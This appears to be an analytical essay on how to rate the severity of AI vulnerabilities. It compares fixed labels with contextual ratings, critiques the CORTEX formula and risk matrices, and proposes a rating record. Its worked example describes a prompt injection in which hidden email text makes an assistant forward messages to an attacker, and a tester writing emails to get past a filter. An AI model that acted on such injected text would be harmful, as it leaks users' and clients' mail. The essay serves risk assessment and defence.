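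Loan default records eventually show when a bank has underestimated its risk. Most AI severity ratings have no similar record to check them against, so a company that understates its risks would be harder to catch.

### How much error can a contextual rating afford?

A simple model with invented numbers helps to weigh these problems against each other. Suppose a finding's true severity averages 6 out of 10 across deployments, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A fixed label of 6 is right on average but typically off by about 2 points in any particular deployment. Its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the rating and the true severity, is 2² = 4.

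Contextual raters assess each deployment separately but make random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Their mean squared error is 1.5² = 2.25, so they do better than the label. If they also shade every rating down by 2 points, their error rises to 1.5² + 2² = 6.25 and the label wins. In general, contextual ratings are more accurate if:

noise² + shading² < variation between deployments²

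With noise of 1.5 points, raters can shade by up to about 1.3 points before the fixed label becomes more accurate.

| Method | Calculation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed label, correct on average | 2² | 4 |
| Fixed label, 2 points too high on average | 2² + 2² | 8 |
| Contextual rating without shading | 1.5² | 2.25 |
| Contextual rating, shaded by 2 points | 1.5² + 2² | 6.25 |
| Average of three shaded ratings | 1.5² ÷ 3 + 2² | 4.75 |
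| 61% fixed label, 39% shaded rating | 0.61² × 4 + 0.39² × 6.25 | 2.44 |

Averaging doesn't remove shading, so three shaded ratings still do worse than a correct label. But assuming that the label is correct on average is generous. CVSS base scores assume a reasonable worst case, which makes them too high for most deployments. If the label is 2 points too high, even the shaded ratings beat it. (Squared error treats overrating and underrating as equally bad, and a hospital might reasonably prefer to overrate.)

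Mixing the label with the shaded rating does better than using either alone, because their errors are unrelated. But raters who know the weights can compensate for them. To take 2 points off the final score, they would only have to lower their own ratings by about 5 points.

Under the model, the case for contextual ratings is stronger for triage. If a team shades all its ratings by the same 2 points, its findings stay in the same order. Suppose two findings have the same fixed label, and their true severities are independent and normally distributed. The label gives no basis for choosing which to address first, but contextual raters will order them correctly about 80% of the time, with or without the shading. Shading causes harm when a rating triggers a duty or when outsiders use it to compare companies.

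Researchers could measure all three inputs. They could estimate how much severity varies by having people with no stake in the result rate the same findings in many real deployments. Independent ratings of identical cases would show how much of the variation is noise. The difference between two raters' scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large as each rater's noise, so if that difference has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, each rater's noise is about 1.5 points. To estimate shading, researchers could copy the bank study and compare ratings of the same case when the rating triggers a duty and when it doesn't.

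Wunder and colleagues' repeat ratings are a starting point for estimating the noise, but they cover only CVSS base scores. Good estimates of the other two quantities don't seem to exist for AI findings.

### Limiting how far a rating can fall

Bank regulators eventually combined the two approaches. Large banks can still use their own models, but American Banker's *Global regulators agree on capital ‘floor’ for remaining Basel rules* reports that they must hold at least 72.5% of the capital required by a standard method. The limits on banks' own models aim to reduce unwarranted variability in their calculations, according to BIS (2017), the international organisation that hosts the banking regulators' committee. Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* criticises the new approach as needlessly complex, and banks that use their own models must now run both calculations.

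A floor on severity ratings would limit shading in the same way. With a label of 6 and a floor of 72.5%, no company could rate its own deployment below 4.35. But some low ratings are correct. A flaw that leaks other users' text does no harm in a product with a single user, yet a floor would make the company rate it as moderately serious. Percentages also mean less on a severity scale than for money. A better rule would probably let a company go one band below the label by itself and require an outside review for anything lower.

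### How CORTEX adds context to a score

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, put context into a single formula. They sorted more than 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database into 29 groups of vulnerabilities, such as prompt injection and leaks of personal data. Each group gets a likelihood (L) from 0 to 5, based on how its number of incidents ranks among the groups, and an impact (I) from 1 to 5. The formula multiplies these, scales the result and adds five modifiers, each between 0 and 1:

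- U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I ÷ 25)
- CORTEX score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

C is the sensitivity of the setting, which is higher for systems that serve children or patients. G is the level of oversight the system needs or has, T is its technical exposure, E is its exposure to the public, and R is the risk left after safeguards. Scores are Critical from 0.85, High from 0.70, Moderate from 0.50 and Low from 0.30.

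Prompt injection has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4, so U is 0.909 and contributes 0.318 to the score. The default modifiers for three kinds of system give these results:

| System | Total from modifiers | Score for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Research model in an isolated environment | 0.358 | 0.68 (Moderate) |
| General-purpose assistant | 0.438 | 0.76 (High) |
| Diagnostic assistant in healthcare | 0.563 | 0.88 (Critical) |

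The order is sensible and easy for an analyst to explain. But the default modifiers describe the system rather than the flaw, so moving from the research model to the healthcare assistant adds the same 0.205 to all 29 groups and leaves their order unchanged, as with a single agent's flaws under AIVSS. Krisper (2021) notes more generally, in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, that a factor with the same value for every risk can't affect their ranking. An analyst could set some modifiers separately for each flaw, but Muhammad and colleagues use one set for their whole scorecard.

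Some of the modifiers are also hard to interpret. G is higher for companies with externally audited AI processes, so getting an audit can raise a system's risk score. R measures leftover risk, so the formula adds it to the score. Lowering R from 0.60 to 0.55 should therefore lower scores by 0.0075, but Muhammad and colleagues write that it raised them by 0.02–0.03 in some simulations.

These simulations tested how stable the scores are. The scores barely moved, with standard deviations of 0.011–0.015, mostly because the chosen input ranges were narrow. This stability doesn't show that two analysts would choose similar modifiers, or that high-scoring flaws cause more harm.

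### The problem with multiplying ranks

Many risk matrices are also based on multiplying likelihood by impact. A risk matrix is a table that turns a likelihood grade and a severity grade into a priority, usually shown as a colour. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined their mathematics and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Matrices can give the same rating to very different risks, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

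In Krisper's example, based on a US military standard, one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both spills count as frequent, but the small one has negligible severity, so the matrix rates it Medium and the large one High. But the machine with the small spills loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the other.

Matrices do worst when the more likely harms are also the milder ones. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) works through this problem with a 2×2 matrix. Suppose a matrix treats a probability above 50% as high and a loss above $50,000 as high:

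| Risk | Probability | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $35,000 | Low | $14,000 |
| B | 15% | $60,000 | Medium | $9,000 |
| C | 60% | $15,000 | Medium | $9,000 |

The matrix ranks the largest risk last. In all three rows, the probability and the loss (as a share of $100,000) add up to 75%. Among risks that follow this pattern, every one rated Low has a larger expected loss than every one rated Medium. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, and a team would do better to choose between a Low and a Medium risk by tossing a coin.

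Likelihood and impact may be negatively correlated across AI risks as a whole, since chatbots constantly make small mistakes and catastrophes are presumably much rarer. But in CORTEX's grades, the two have a positive correlation of about 0.4 across its 29 groups, so Cox's worst case doesn't apply to the scorecard.

Other parts of the critique do apply. L and I are ordinal, so they give only an order, like finishing places in a race. Krisper objects that multiplying such numbers has no defined meaning. In CORTEX, prompt injection (5 × 4) ties with leaks of personal data (4 × 5) at 0.756. If each step in impact stood for ten times as much harm and each step in likelihood for twice as many incidents, the leaks would be five times as risky as prompt injection.

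Ranks also hide the size of differences. Cultural bias in training data, with 24 incidents, gets a likelihood grade of 3, while deepfakes, with 25, and leaks of personal data, with 35, both get a 4. A difference of one incident can therefore change the grade when a difference of ten does not. If incidents doubled in every group, no likelihood grade would change.

A further problem is that the lowest rank gives two groups a likelihood of 0, although the database has two incidents for one and three for the other. Multiplying by 0 removes the effect of impact, so the groups tie at 0.438 even though their impacts are 2 and 4. In a healthcare assistant, the modifiers alone would make both groups Moderate.

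The formula's curve also flattens as risk rises, although Muhammad and colleagues chose it to amplify the most serious combinations. Raising L × I from 0 to 5 adds 0.451 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041.

Despite these problems, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) strongly recommends risk matrices to AI developers, partly because they are easy to use and let a company compare catastrophic risks with ordinary ones. It also warns that ratings depend on how finely a company divides its risks. Splitting one risk into several gives each part a lower likelihood and impact, so a company could make a serious problem look like a list of minor ones.

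Risk matrices can be improved if there are outcomes to check them against. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a way to evaluate weather warnings consistently. Forecasters soon find out whether a storm arrived, but most AI severity ratings get no such test. Even in established engineering, Leveson knows of no scientific evaluation of the matrix's accuracy (*Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*).

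Krisper would drop matrices and estimate ranges for probability and loss instead. For AI, the ranges would often be very wide, but a range of 0.1% to 10% at least shows how little the rater knows, which a grade of "3" does not. A team could still add a colour or band as a summary.

### A record with fixed and changing parts

An organisation doesn't have to choose between a label that never changes and one that changes whenever somebody asks. It could keep a record for each finding in which some parts stay fixed and others have to be kept up to date:

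| Part | Contents | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | What goes wrong, the model version, the test conditions and the success rate | Only to correct an error |
| Default rating | A cautious rating for deployments that nobody has assessed | When evidence about the finding or attacks on it changes |
| Setting | Users, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and the chosen baseline | When the deployment changes |
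| Rating | Estimated probability and loss, and the resulting band | At each assessment, with old ratings kept |
| Validity | Date, expiry date and events that require a new assessment | At each assessment |
| Rater | A named person, their employer and any stake in the result | At each assessment |

The most useful triggers for recomputing a rating would be new tools or permissions, retraining, published attacks and the failure of a safeguard. No list of triggers will be complete, so the rating also needs an expiry date. Leveson argues that systems tend to move towards higher risk over time, often in ways that nobody can predict. When a rating expires, the default should apply again, so that a company can't keep a low rating by neglecting to review it.

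The baseline should stay the same from one assessment to the next, because changing it can hide a growing risk. If it does change, the record should include the rating under both the old and the new baseline.

Raising a rating should take less evidence than lowering it. A credible report would be enough to raise a rating provisionally, but lowering it would require a test by someone who doesn't benefit from the result. This is more flexible than Anthropic's ban on setting a jailbreak's level below the computed one, because good evidence could still lower a rating.

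### One flaw in an email assistant

Suppose a tester finds that hidden text in an incoming message can make an email assistant forward other messages to the attacker. The attack works in 30 of 100 attempts. The baseline attacker is an outsider who can send email but has no password.

A florist and a law firm both use the assistant. The florist's version drafts replies and waits for somebody to press "send", while the law firm's sends messages by itself and can search client files. As of 1 March, nobody is known to have used the attack.

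By 1 September, someone has published a working version of the attack, and the florist has let the assistant send messages without approval. The law firm has bought a filter whose maker says it stops 95% of such attacks. In this invented example, an expected loss over the next year is rated Low if it is below $1,000, Medium below $10,000, High below $100,000, and Critical at $100,000 or more.

| Deployment and date | Chance of a successful attack | Loss if it succeeds | Expected loss | Rating |
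|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florist, 1 March | 0.5% | $10,000 | $50 | Low |
| Law firm, 1 March | 4% | $500,000 | $20,000 | High |
| Florist, 1 September | 15% | $10,000 | $1,500 | Medium |
| Law firm, 1 September, filter not counted | 20% | $500,000 | $100,000 | Critical |
| Law firm, 1 September, filter as advertised | 1% | $500,000 | $5,000 | Medium |

The published attack is enough to raise the law firm's rating to Critical immediately. The only evidence so far that the filter justifies a Medium rating comes from the company that sells it, so the firm hires an independent tester. The tester writes new emails designed to get past the filter and finds that it stops 60% of them. With the filter, the chance of a successful attack is 8% and the expected loss is $40,000, so the rating falls only to High.

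The loss from a successful attack is 50 times as large at the law firm as at the florist, but neither loss changes between March and September. A reader can see this because the record keeps probability and loss in separate columns.

A fixed label of High would have been right for the law firm in March, but it would have made the florist hurry to deal with an expected loss of $50.

### Who would pay, and what could go wrong

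The vendor would pay to document the finding and set the default rating, since it has the best access to the model and needs to do this only once. A public body could track attacks, as CISA does for ordinary software. Customers would pay only if they wanted a different rating. The law firm, for example, would pay to test its filter because it wants the lower rating.

Vendors could save customers time by publishing a short list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the assistant can send messages without approval. If 10,000 customers each spend three minutes answering these instead of half an hour on an open-ended assessment, the total falls from 5,000 hours to 500. Auditors can also check the answers more easily.

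Even so, expiry dates could create more work than people can handle. NIST has stopped re-analysing every software flaw whose record changes, and a company with thousands of findings could also fall behind. Its staff might then renew ratings without reading them. It would be better to give minor findings later expiry dates and to let software detect triggers, for example by monitoring changes to an agent's permissions.

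Making ratings easier to raise than to lower could also push them steadily upwards. Suppose that each year 10% of the correct ratings are wrongly raised, and nobody pays to correct them. After five years, about 41% of the ratings will be too high, and teams will start to ignore them. Provisional increases therefore need a deadline for review. A small organisation such as a florist is unlikely to hire an independent tester, so somebody other than the customer may have to fund the tests.

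Naming the rater makes conflicts of interest easier to spot, but it may also make raters too cautious, because people are more likely to blame them for a rating that was too low. Publishing the facts about each deployment would help attackers find weak targets, so companies would have to keep part of the record private, which would make outside checks harder.

The record would work least well for models whose weights anyone can download. Their developers could document the finding and publish a default rating, but would rarely learn when people had changed the model or what they had connected to it. Most copies would therefore keep the default rating indefinitely, so it is especially important to set it cautiously.
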